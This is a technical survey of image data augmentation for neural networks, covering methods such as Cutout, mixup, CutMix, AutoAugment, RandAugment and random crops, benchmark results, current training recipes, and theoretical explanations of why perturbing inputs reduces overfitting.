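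The first version of Cutout covered the part of the image to which the network had responded most strongly. Covering a square in a random place worked just as well and was simpler, so it became the final method. Letting the square extend past the edge of the image turned out to be critical, probably because the network then also trained on some nearly complete images. The size of the covered area mattered more than its shape. The best square was 16 pixels wide for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 but 8 pixels wide for CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes. A large enough square made the network worse than one trained without Cutout. On CIFAR-10, adding Cutout to cropping and mirroring lowered the error of a strong network from 3.87% to 3.08%.

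mixup blends two whole photographs. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, write each label as a list of numbers, with 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, so that the blend of two examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda)\, y_j$$

The program draws $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$. The setting $\alpha$ controls how even the blends are. At $\alpha = 1$, all proportions are equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.2$, which the paper uses for some ImageNet networks, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph.

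Mixup's blended images don't look like real photographs, and making them requires no knowledge of the classes. Mixup trains the network to shift its prediction gradually from one class to the other as one image fades into the other. Blending only images of the same class did not bring the same gains, so mixing the labels seems essential. Mixup also makes it harder for the network to memorise training examples. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, an ordinary network ended with a test error of 44.6%, compared with 12.7% for one trained with mixup at $\alpha = 32$.

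CutMix combines the two ideas by filling the erased area with a piece of another photograph. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda)\, y_B$$

where $M$ is a mask with 0 inside a random rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so that it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 112 by 112 pixels from the bowl photograph replaces the same part of the cup photograph.

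Yun and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25.6 million parameters. All four networks also trained on random crops and mirror images.

| Method | Training picture | Label | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | A cup | Cup | 23.68% |
| Cutout | A cup with a blank square | Cup | 22.93% |
| mixup | A cup at 75% strength under a bowl at 25% | 0.75 cup, 0.25 bowl | 22.58% |
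| CutMix | A cup with a quarter of the picture replaced by part of a bowl | 0.75 cup, 0.25 bowl | 21.40% |

These are the best scores at any point during training, so they are all slightly too high. The ranking is probably right, but it does not hold for every task. When the group reused the networks to find objects within a picture, the network trained with mixup scored 73.9, the one trained without it scored 75.6, and the CutMix network scored 76.7. The group suggests that mixup's see-through blends make it harder for a network to learn where objects are.

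### Choosing the perturbations automatically

By 2018 engineers could choose from dozens of operations, each with a strength and a probability, and the best choice differed between datasets. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated this choice with a search over 16 operations, including rotation, shearing, changes of brightness, and inverting all the colours. A policy was a set of five pairs of operations. Each operation had one of ten strengths and one of eleven probabilities, which gives $(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies.

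The search worked by trial and error:

1. A small network, the controller, proposes a policy.
2. A second small network trains with that policy on a reduced dataset, for example 4,000 images from CIFAR-10.
3. Its accuracy on held-back images serves as the reward that adjusts the controller.

After about 15,000 proposals, the program merged the five best policies into one with 25 pairs and applied a randomly chosen pair to each training image. For photographs of house numbers, the best policies often inverted the colours, since digits may be light on dark or dark on light, and sheared the picture, since people photograph house numbers at an angle. For CIFAR-10, the search favoured colour changes but almost never chose inversion.

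AutoAugment raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%. Its best CIFAR-10 network had an error of 4.4% on a newly collected test set, compared with 7.0% for the previous best. Its policies usually helped on datasets other than the one they came from. By contrast, Cutout raised the error from 13.2% to 32.5% on a set of only 1,000 house-number images.

Searching for the ImageNet policy took 15,000 hours on a graphics processor, and searching for the CIFAR-10 policy took 5,000. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) estimated that the CIFAR-10 search cost about $7,500 and that its own method cost $7.50, with almost the same error on CIFAR-10 (1.46% for its own method, 1.48% for the earlier one). *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2019) also cut the search time by orders of magnitude.

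It was unclear how much the search itself contributed. A standard CIFAR-10 network had an error of 2.6% with the policy the search found. With entirely random policies, its error averaged 3.1%. Cubuk and colleagues called that an appreciable improvement, but the same network also had an error of 3.1% with Cutout and no policy. If the runs with random policies included Cutout, as the main experiments did, a typical random policy did not reduce the error further.

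The next method, *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), removed nearly all of the search. It applies $N$ operations to each image, drawn at random from a list of 14, all at the same strength $M$, so an engineer only has to try a few values of $N$ and $M$ on the real task. On ResNet-50 it matched AutoAugment. On the much larger EfficientNet-B7 it reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for ordinary augmentation.

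The difference on the large network probably arises because AutoAugment tuned its distortion strengths on small networks and small datasets, while the RandAugment experiments showed that larger networks do best with stronger distortion. Larger training sets also did best with stronger distortion, which is surprising because small datasets usually need more regularisation. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong distortion obscures the little information in a small dataset.

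*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the last two settings. It applies a single randomly chosen operation at a random strength.

| Method | Possible policies to search | Extra computation, in training runs | ResNet-50 accuracy, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | About $10^{32}$ | 40 to 800 | 76.3% → 77.6% |
| Fast AutoAugment | About $10^{32}$ | 1 | 76.3% → 77.6% |
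| RandAugment | About $10^{2}$ | 4 to 80 | 76.3% → 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | None | 0 | 77.2% → 78.1% |

Müller and Hutter conclude that TrivialAugment outperforms the earlier methods, but in the table it starts from a better baseline and gains 0.9 points, while the others gain 1.3. On CIFAR-100, RandAugment and TrivialAugment both improved a standard network by 2.1 points over their respective baselines. A safer conclusion is that TrivialAugment does about as well as the earlier methods without a search, which is remarkable given that an earlier search took 15,000 hours. People still have to choose the operations and the range of strengths. All four methods aim to improve accuracy on clean images, whereas AugMix combines several altered versions of one image to improve robustness to corruption.

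### Longer training calls for stronger augmentation

Results in several of these papers hint that strong augmentation needs many epochs, or passes through the training data, to help much. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup lowered ResNet-50's error only from 23.5% to 23.3% when training lasted 90 epochs. After 200 epochs, the error was 22.1% with mixup and 23.6% without it. Networks needed 80 to 100 epochs to benefit fully from an AutoAugment policy. Yun and colleagues trained for 300 epochs because Cutout, mixup and CutMix all take longer to converge.

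In the most thorough test of this link, *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (October 2026), Chou trained 522 vision transformers on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. The study used ViT-S/16, which has 22 million parameters.

The study began when Chou tried to reproduce another group's results in PyTorch and the training loss did not match. The cause was the random resized crop. PyTorch draws the crop's area uniformly, as Szegedy and colleagues had described. TensorFlow, the library behind the original results, draws the crop's height uniformly. Area grows with the square of height, so the chance of an area below $A$ grows with $\sqrt{A}$. The probability density is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$, which makes small crops more common than in PyTorch. If the smallest allowed crop is 5% of the image, about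 36% of TensorFlow's crops cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with 21% of PyTorch's (ignoring crops that don't fit). The TensorFlow code had been essentially the same for nine years.

Chou trained networks with both versions, for five training lengths and six lower bounds on the crop's area. A smaller lower bound means stronger augmentation. Each figure is the average top-1 accuracy of three networks, in per cent:

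| Epochs | Version | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | PyTorch | 67.08 | 67.35 | 68.26 | 68.74 | 69.26 | **69.67** |
| 30 | TensorFlow | 64.59 | 65.55 | 67.03 | 68.06 | 68.78 | **69.15** |
| 60 | PyTorch | 74.35 | 74.77 | 74.86 | 75.08 | 75.20 | **75.55** |
| 60 | TensorFlow | 72.77 | 73.43 | 74.29 | 74.77 | 74.99 | **75.25** |
| 90 | PyTorch | 76.81 | 76.92 | 77.21 | 77.21 | **77.35** | 77.16 |
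| 90 | TensorFlow | 75.76 | 76.25 | 76.77 | 77.03 | **77.21** | 77.16 |
| 150 | PyTorch | 78.58 | 78.64 | **78.75** | 78.70 | 78.51 | 78.43 |
| 150 | TensorFlow | 77.90 | 78.29 | **78.60** | 78.59 | 78.52 | 78.39 |
| 300 | PyTorch | **79.80** | 79.73 | 79.62 | 79.18 | 79.13 | 78.86 |
| 300 | TensorFlow | 79.43 | **79.75** | 79.64 | 79.49 | 79.20 | 79.01 |

The best lower bound falls from 25% or more at 30 epochs to 5% or less at 300. At 30 epochs, PyTorch's smallest bound scores 2.6 points lower than its largest. At 300 epochs, the largest scores 0.9 points lower than the smallest. The choice hardly matters at 150 epochs, where all six PyTorch results lie within about 0.3 points of each other. The usual bound of 8% is therefore a good choice for long training but too low for short training.

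TensorFlow's crop does worse in most settings, for example by 1.8 points at 30 epochs with a bound of 5%, but at 300 epochs the two versions are about equal. This pattern is consistent with extra small crops acting as stronger augmentation, but that does not fully explain it, since TensorFlow's version usually did worse even when Chou compared settings of equal strength.

Chou measured the strength of cropping by the smallest 5% of crops. In one experiment, the lower bound on crop size was 5% of the image, but small crops were so rare that only about one in twenty covered less than 27%. Networks trained this way performed much like those trained with an ordinary lower bound of 20% to 25%. A few very small crops therefore have little effect, and the strength depends on how small the crops are at the lower end of the distribution. Chou recommends drawing crop sizes from a distribution that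 tapers off towards zero instead of stopping abruptly. This method did as well as PyTorch's or slightly better in most settings, and its performance fell less when the strength did not suit the length of training.

The link held when Chou switched to Scion, a different method of updating the parameters. Raising the lower bound from 5% to 25% improved accuracy at 30 epochs from 73.31% to 74.46%. Changing the bound at 90 and 300 epochs improved accuracy by only about 0.1 points, which could be chance. Correcting the test labels for pictures with several objects did not change the pattern either.

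Chou conjectures that strong augmentation delays memorisation, and that the best strength is the one at which memorisation starts just as training ends. The experiments cover one type of network and one dataset and measure only clean accuracy, so the best crop for corrupted or newly collected images could be different. Extra training may also help only up to a point. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) argues that training for too long with mixup can make a network worse on new data.

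The study found a second programming error, in the published code for RandAugment. The contrast operation miscalculates the average brightness, so it tends to brighten or darken the image instead of changing the contrast. The code also has 16 operations, not the 14 in the paper. Two groups that report the same augmentation may therefore have trained on noticeably different pictures.

### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

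*Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a typical current recipe for training on ImageNet for 300 epochs:

- a random resized crop of 8% to 100% of the area, with a ratio between 3/4 and 4/3;
- mirroring, half the time;
- RandAugment at strength 9;
- random erasing, a relative of Cutout that blanks out a random rectangle, for a quarter of the images;
- mixup with $\alpha = 0.8$ and CutMix with $\alpha = 1$.

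*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses the same crop and mixing settings. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) adds a little colour variation, calls the combination standard, and names it after DeiT, a 2021 vision transformer.

*Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) mixes every training image with another in its full recipe, using mixup half the time and CutMix the other half. At $\alpha = 0.8$, only about a quarter of the mixup blends are at least 90% one photograph, compared with two thirds at the $\alpha = 0.2$ used in 2017. A network trained this way rarely receives an intact photograph before testing.

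Shorter training sometimes uses weaker augmentation, in line with Chou's results. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) trains an already capable network for another 25 epochs, with crops of at least 40% of the image, RandAugment at strength 7 and no erasing. But *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses the full recipe, including crops down to 8%, when it trains such a network for another 100 epochs. *TreemapMix* (2026) shortens recipes written for 450 to 600 epochs to 110 and still mixes every image in its standard comparisons. Chou's experiments varied only the crop, so they don't show whether that mixing is too strong.

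Comparisons with "no augmentation" need some care because the baseline may still perturb images. The runs labelled "No Aug" in *TreemapMix* still use mixup and CutMix, and every variant in *Muon in Vision Transformers* includes random crops and mirroring, even when all other augmentations are switched off.

Random crops are also used to train models on images without labels. The public recipe for DINOv3, as *Growing to See* (2026) describes it, takes two large crops of each photograph, covering 32% to 100% of its area, and eight small ones, covering 5% to 32%. It also varies the colours, blurs some crops and turns some grey. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes only the large crops, while another, the student, learns to give matching outputs for all the crops. The perturbations therefore define the training task, though some self-supervised models can be trained with few of them.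 *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) applies an earlier version of this recipe to street photographs, then continues training with crops that keep the original proportions.

Models that learn from photographs and their captions often use fewer kinds of perturbation. *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 2.3 billion captioned images, uses heavy random cropping, changes of brightness and colour saturation, and mirroring. Cropping removes part of the scene, so the network has to use the whole caption to match it with the picture. Mirroring reverses any writing in the picture, but it did not harm the model's ability to read text. Some versions of *SigLIP 2* (2025) also distort an image's proportions, but they do this to fit the image into the network's input rather than as augmentation. A variant called NaFlex largely preserves the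 proportions.

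## Why does perturbing the inputs reduce overfitting?

The simplest explanation is that altered copies are extra data, and more data makes it harder for a network to fit chance patterns. This is only part of the answer, because engineers also improve accuracy by training on noisy pictures, pictures with blanked-out squares and blends of two objects, none of which look like the photographs in the test set. Researchers have worked out several other explanations since the early 1990s. The oldest start with random noise, which is the easiest perturbation to analyse.

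### Noise acts as a penalty on steep slopes

Suppose a network has a single output $f(x)$ and a squared-error loss, $(f(x)-y)^2$. Each time the program uses an example, it adds a small, independent random number $\varepsilon_i$, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, to every input value $x_i$. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) worked out what training then minimises.

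1. Expand the network's output as a Taylor series in the noise:
$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \varepsilon_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$
The first derivatives measure how steeply the output changes with each input value. The second derivatives measure how quickly those slopes change.

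2. Put this into the squared error and drop every product of three or more noise values:
$$(f-y)^2 + 2(f-y)\sum_i \varepsilon_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + (f-y)\sum_{i,j} \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

3. Average over the noise. Each $\varepsilon_i$ averages to 0, so the second term disappears. The product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and to 0 otherwise, which leaves
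$$(f-y)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 (f-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

4. Drop the last term. At the minimum, $f(x)$ differs from the average correct answer for $x$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. The last term multiplies this difference by another $\sigma^2$, so once averaged over the possible answers it is of order $\sigma^4$, which is negligible for small noise.

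What remains is the original loss plus the noise variance times the squared gradient of the output. Webb had already derived the version with both extra terms in 1993, and Bishop showed that the second could go. (Bishop's paper prints an additional factor of one half in that term, which makes no difference to the result.)

The penalty on derivatives discourages overfitting because fitting accidental details of the training data usually requires a steep slope. If one image has a wrong label and all its neighbours have the right one, the output has to rise and fall within a short distance to match the wrong label. With the penalty, those steep slopes add more to the loss than failing to match that label would. Mathematicians call this kind of penalty Tikhonov regularisation.

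Bishop's derivation assumes that the noise is small compared with the distance over which the output's slope changes, that the network is flexible enough to produce the average correct answer for every input, and that the dataset is very large. The last term vanishes only near the minimum. Elsewhere it can be large and negative, so Bishop advises against using the version with both terms as a training loss. The equivalence also applies only to the location of the minimum, and training with noise may take a different path to it.

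For the cross-entropy loss, which is more common in classification, the penalty divides the squared slope by $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the probability the network gives to a class. The penalty for a given slope is therefore about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5.

An earlier result does not need small noise. Reed, Marks and Oh, in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (1992), considered a network with one hidden layer, a linear output, and hidden neurons whose response follows the cumulative bell curve. Its average output under Gaussian noise is exactly the output of the same network with every hidden neuron's weight vector $w$ shortened to

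$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2 \|w\|^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks to 0.89, one of length 10 shrinks to 1.96, and none can stay longer than 2. A long weight vector makes a neuron switch abruptly from off to on, so limiting its length also limits steepness. Averaging over thousands of noisy inputs took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, while rescaling the weights took a few seconds and gave nearly the same answer. However, the formula gives the average output of an already trained network and does not prove that training on noisy inputs would produce the rescaled network.

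### Two features that both give the answer

A linear model with two inputs shows how noise can change which cues a model uses. Suppose every cup in a dataset stands on a kitchen table and every bowl on a desk. The target $y$ is 1 for a cup and −1 for a bowl. The feature $x_1$ describes the object's shape, and $x_2$ describes the furniture. Both always equal $y$ in the training data.

The model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Without noise, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and even 5 and −4, so the data give no reason to prefer shape to furniture.

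Now add noise of variance 0.25 to both features. A linear model has no second derivatives, so the formula is exact for noise of any size, and the average loss is

$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + 0.25\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. For $w_1$, this gives $2(w_1+w_2-1) + 0.5\,w_1 = 0$, and the equation for $w_2$ is the same except that its last term is $0.5\,w_2$. The two weights must therefore be equal. Calling their shared value $w$, we get $4.5\,w = 2$, so $w \approx 0.44$. The noise makes the model rely equally on both cues.

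If only the furniture feature has noise, the loss becomes $(w_1+w_2-1)^2 + 0.25\,w_2^2$. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the loss is lowest when the model doesn't use the furniture.

The last column shows the output for a cup on a desk, where $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. A positive output means "cup".

| Noise on | Weight of shape | Weight of furniture | Output for a cup on a desk |
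|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Any two weights that add up to 1 | | Could be anything |
| Both features | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Furniture only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape only | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Perturbing one of two cues makes the model rely on the other. This helps if the perturbed cue is a shortcut, so the engineer has to know which cue to perturb. In the last row, the noise falls on the useful feature instead, and the model calls the cup a bowl.

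The weight on furniture falls to zero only because shape is a perfect cue. Suppose instead that shape equals the target plus natural noise of variance 0.5. With noise of variance 0.25 on the furniture, the best weights are 0.29 for shape and 0.57 for furniture, so the model still relies mainly on the shortcut. Raising the variance of the furniture noise to 2 changes the weights to 0.57 for shape and 0.14 for furniture. When a shortcut is more reliable than the real cue, it therefore takes a strong perturbation to make the model rely mainly on the real cue.

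### From noise to rotations and shifts

Noise on every pixel penalises slopes in all directions equally. Engineers often know something more specific, for example that a slightly rotated 7 is still a 7. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop* (1991), turned this kind of knowledge into a penalty. To compute it, a program rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel, and divides by the angle. The result is a tangent vector $v$, which lists how fast each pixel changes as the image starts to turn. The network's output changes at the rate $\nabla f(x)\cdot v$, and training minimises

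$$(f(x)-y)^2 + \mu\,\big(\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The output can still change steeply in other directions, so the network can still tell a 7 from a 1. Each further kind of transformation needs its own tangent vector. The penalties then also cover small combinations, because a small shift and a small rotation together change the image by the sum of their two vectors.

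Simard and colleagues preferred penalizing the network's slope to training on distorted copies, because each copy is so similar to its original that it adds little information. In a toy task, a network with one input had to learn a function that is flat around three points. Training on several points from each flat stretch took 8,000 passes. Training on one point per stretch, with a penalty on the slope there, took 1,300 passes. Each pass also took less computation, so training was about ten times faster overall. However, the task suits the penalty unusually well, and distorted copies still became the usual method.

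The two methods turn out to be closely related. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (1994), started from the average squared error on transformed inputs $t(x)$ whose labels have not changed. Adding and subtracting $f(x)$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(t(x)))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(t(x))-f(x))^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))(f(t(x))-f(x))\big]$$

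The first term on the right is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any change in the output when the input is transformed. The third measures whether the network's errors are correlated with those changes. It is zero if the output does not change under the transformation, or if the network already gives the average correct answer for every input. The equation is exact, so it also holds for strong transformations, provided that the labels stay correct.

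For small random transformations that average out to no change, the second term becomes the tangent prop penalty, with $\mu$ equal to the variance of the transformation. For example, rotating images by random angles with a standard deviation of 5 degrees (0.087 radians) acts like tangent prop with $\mu \approx 0.0076$. Bishop's result is the special case in which the transformation moves the input by a random amount in every direction.

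As in Bishop's derivation, the third term becomes negligible only for a sufficiently flexible network near its optimum. The match also breaks down for large distortions. An engineer can increase $\mu$ indefinitely but not the rotation, because a 6 eventually becomes a 9. Leen compared the two methods only at their optima and did not examine how they differ during training.

### Different perturbations penalise different directions

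For linear models with squared loss, a similar formula is exact for a wide range of perturbations. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, assumed that the perturbed copies of each example average out to the original. Training on them then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + n\, w^\top C\, w$$

where the matrix $C$ is the covariance of the perturbed copies around their originals, averaged over the training set. It records how far the perturbation moves each feature, and which features it moves together. In the cup example with noise on the furniture only, $C$ has a single non-zero entry, 0.25, for the furniture.

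The formula shows that different perturbations shrink the weights differently. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, there are more examples than features, and one feature has variance $\lambda$. Adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies that feature's ordinary least-squares weight by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a feature of variance 4 keeps 94% of its weight, while a feature of variance 0.1 keeps only 29%. Random masking, which sets each feature to zero with probability $\beta$ and scales up the remaining ones to compensate, multiplies every weight by $1-\beta$, regardless of the feature's variance.

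Noise suppresses features that vary little, whereas masking affects all features alike. Lin and colleagues describe this difference in terms of the data's spectrum, the list of variances along its main directions. Augmentation has the same effect as rescaling the spectrum and then applying an ordinary penalty on large weights. Masking and Cutout tend to even out the spectrum, while plain noise only adds the same constant to every variance.

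Whether augmentation helps depends on where the useful information is. Lin and colleagues split the error on new data into variance, which comes from fitting accidental patterns in the training data, and bias, which comes from shrinking weights that the model needed. Their theorems assume that the true rule is linear and that extreme values are rare. Augmentation often lowers the variance and raises the bias. When a model with more parameters than training examples predicts numbers, the added bias frequently outweighs the reduction in variance. Bias does less harm in classification because only the sign of the output matters. The cup model with noise on both features outputs 0.89 instead of 1 for a cup on the kitchen table, but it still classifies the cup correctly because the output is positive.

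### Averaging over copies reduces variance

A different argument applies when the perturbed data are as realistic as the originals. Chen and colleagues consider transformations that form a group, so each can be undone, and applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one from the group. They first assume exact invariance, which means that the transformed data have exactly the same distribution as the originals. If the transformation is mirroring photographs of cups, for example, every view must be exactly as common as its mirror image.

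Let $h(X)$ be anything a program computes from a random example $X$, such as the gradient that tells it how to change the parameters. Let $\bar{h}(X)$ be the average of $h$ over all transformed versions of that example. Both have the same mean, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\,h(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar{h}(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_t\, h(t(X))\big]$$

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging never increases the variance. Averaging lowers the variance by the amount that $h$ varies, on average, between copies of the same example. If the model already treats all the copies alike, the variance stays the same.

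In one simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated 100 numbers from noisy measurements, knowing that the list was the same forwards and backwards. Each number therefore had two measurements, and using both cut the mean squared error from about 1 to about 0.5. The gain can be larger when the data has more symmetries. For a two-layer network with quadratic neurons and inputs of $d$ numbers, they estimated an efficiency gain of about $d/2$ when any circular shift of the input leaves the answer unchanged.

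The penalties in the earlier accounts usually introduce some bias, but under exact invariance, augmentation reduces variance without adding bias. Mirroring comes close to exact invariance, but noise and strong crops do not. When the distribution of the copies only approximately matches that of the original data, augmentation introduces a bias. Chen and colleagues bound this bias using the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance the original data would have to move to match the copies' distribution. Augmentation then helps if it reduces variance by more than the bias it adds.

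The formula for the variance is very general, but proving that augmentation gives better parameters requires further assumptions. One theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Another keeps the number of parameters fixed while the dataset grows without limit. Neither setting describes a large neural network. The same paper also has a theorem for wide two-layer networks, but it gives only an upper bound on the error.

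### Augmentation changes which features a network learns

Noise penalties and averaging describe the solution that training should reach. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) studied how training reaches it in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*. In their example, a network learns to detect cows from photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The network may learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows in a desert. Blurring the images removes much of the grass's texture but leaves the cow's shape, so the shape becomes easier to learn than the grass.

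They proved a version of this for simplified data. Each example contains one of $K$ useful features, such as a left-facing or a right-facing cow, and a patch of random noise unique to that example. The network can get a training example right either by learning the feature or by memorising the noise, and the outcome depends on which happens first.

Every example that contains a useful feature pushes the network towards learning it, so the speed of learning is proportional to the share $\rho$ of examples with that feature. A noise patch gets a push from only one of the $n$ examples. If the patch has strength $s$, the network memorises it at a speed proportional to $s^q/n$, where $q$ (at least 3 here) describes how sharply the neurons respond. Apart from constant factors, the network learns the feature only if

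$$\rho > \frac{s^q}{n}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 images, $s^q = 50$, and 1% of the cows face left. The threshold is 5%, so the network learns right-facing cows and memorises the left-facing ones. Mirrored copies double the dataset to 2,000 images and lower the threshold to 2.5%. They also raise the share of left-facing cows to 50%, so the network learns both kinds.

The proof covers a two-layer network with a specially chosen activation function, trained for a time fixed in advance on inputs whose dimension is much larger than the square of the number of examples. Shen and colleagues doubt that any of these restrictions is essential. In this model, a nonlinear network starts to memorise at noise levels where a linear one would still learn the features, so augmentation helps nonlinear networks in more situations.

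In one experiment, researchers added an artificial misleading feature to CIFAR-10 images and moved it at random by up to two pixels on each pass through the data. Test performance improved significantly, even though the other pixels stayed the same. The network received no new views of the objects and no information about their symmetries, so the improvement must have come from making the misleading feature harder to learn.

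This account also fits the fact that augmentation doesn't always make a network invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2019), cited by Shen and colleagues, found that networks trained with many shifts and changes of scale could still react to a one-pixel shift when the image was very unlike the training data.

### How much of the benefit is extra data?

Geiping and colleagues ran the most useful experiments for separating these explanations. They compared augmentation with real data by calculating an exchange rate for each perturbation. This rate is the number of images an unaugmented network needs to match an augmented one, divided by the 48,000 images the augmented one trained on. A rate of 2 means the perturbation is as good as doubling the dataset, and a rate below 1 means it does harm.

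They tested the networks on held-out images from CINIC-10, which also supplied the training images, and on CIFAR-10, which has the same classes but slightly different image processing.

| Perturbation | Exchange rate on CINIC-10 | Exchange rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 1.88 | 1.66 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 |
| Mirroring and random crops | 3.79 | 1.94 |
| Changes of perspective | 2.50 | 4.34 (extrapolated) |
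| TrivialAugment alone | 2.12 | 4.78 (extrapolated) |
| Turning upside down | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| Colour changes | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 |

Mirroring behaves much like extra data. Adding one mirrored copy of every image to the originals gave a rate of 1.89, so each copy was worth about nine tenths of a new photograph. The rate for random mirroring was also about 1.9 for two other convolutional networks, but only 1.41 for ConvMixer, a newer design.

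The benefit of adding upside-down images is harder to explain as the effect of extra data. A network trained only on upside-down copies did as well as one trained on 5% of the original images, so the copies are very poor substitutes for upright images. Yet adding one upside-down copy of every image to the originals gave a rate of 1.30. On CIFAR-10, however, adding such copies made the network worse.

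A more controlled experiment used one photograph from each of ten classes. The network received rotated versions of these photographs and had to identify the original of each. No rotation can turn a photograph into its mirror image or a crop, so mirroring and cropping could not produce anything resembling the test images. Both still improved accuracy, cropping by a large amount. Extra data of the same kind cannot explain this improvement, but a penalty on steep slopes or a change in the features could.

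Invariance alone doesn't explain the benefit either. On small and medium datasets, networks built to give the same output for an image and its mirror image did worse than ordinary networks trained with mirroring. They caught up only on larger datasets.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that augmentation also helps by adding randomness to training. New perturbations at every step keep the gradients varied late in training, when a network trained without augmentation has fitted its data and its gradients hardly vary. This variation may steer training towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Many researchers associate flat minima with better performance on new data. The group measured flatness by how far they could move the parameters in a random direction before the training loss reached 1.

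| Training on CIFAR-10 | Variation of gradients at the end | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Mirroring and crops, new at every step | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Mirroring and crops, four fixed copies of each image | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| TrivialAugment with mirroring and crops, new at every step | 31.3 | 20.1 |

Flatness and variation clearly rise together in these results, but flatness is probably not the main reason augmentation works, because much of the benefit comes without it. Networks trained on four fixed copies with mirroring and crops ended up in slightly sharper minima than networks trained without augmentation. Yet on CINIC-10, four fixed copies had an exchange rate of 2.94, most of the way to the 3.79 for new perturbations at every step. In a repeat with another network on CIFAR-100, random mirroring and crops left flatness almost unchanged, at 7.79 compared with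 7.78. Flatness may still explain some of the additional gain from new perturbations at every step.

### Theory in 2026

Recent theory tries to cover more kinds of augmentation under fewer assumptions. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The bound depends on three quantities:

- how far augmentation changes the distribution of the data;
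- how strongly the trained model depends on the particular training examples;
- how strongly it depends on the particular random perturbations that the program happened to draw.

Without augmentation, the result reduces to an older bound that contains only the second quantity. The paper concludes that perturbations should be realistic, which is safe advice, but an upper bound can't show that unrealistic perturbations fail. In the rotation experiment, crops worked well even though the rule that generated the data could not have produced them.

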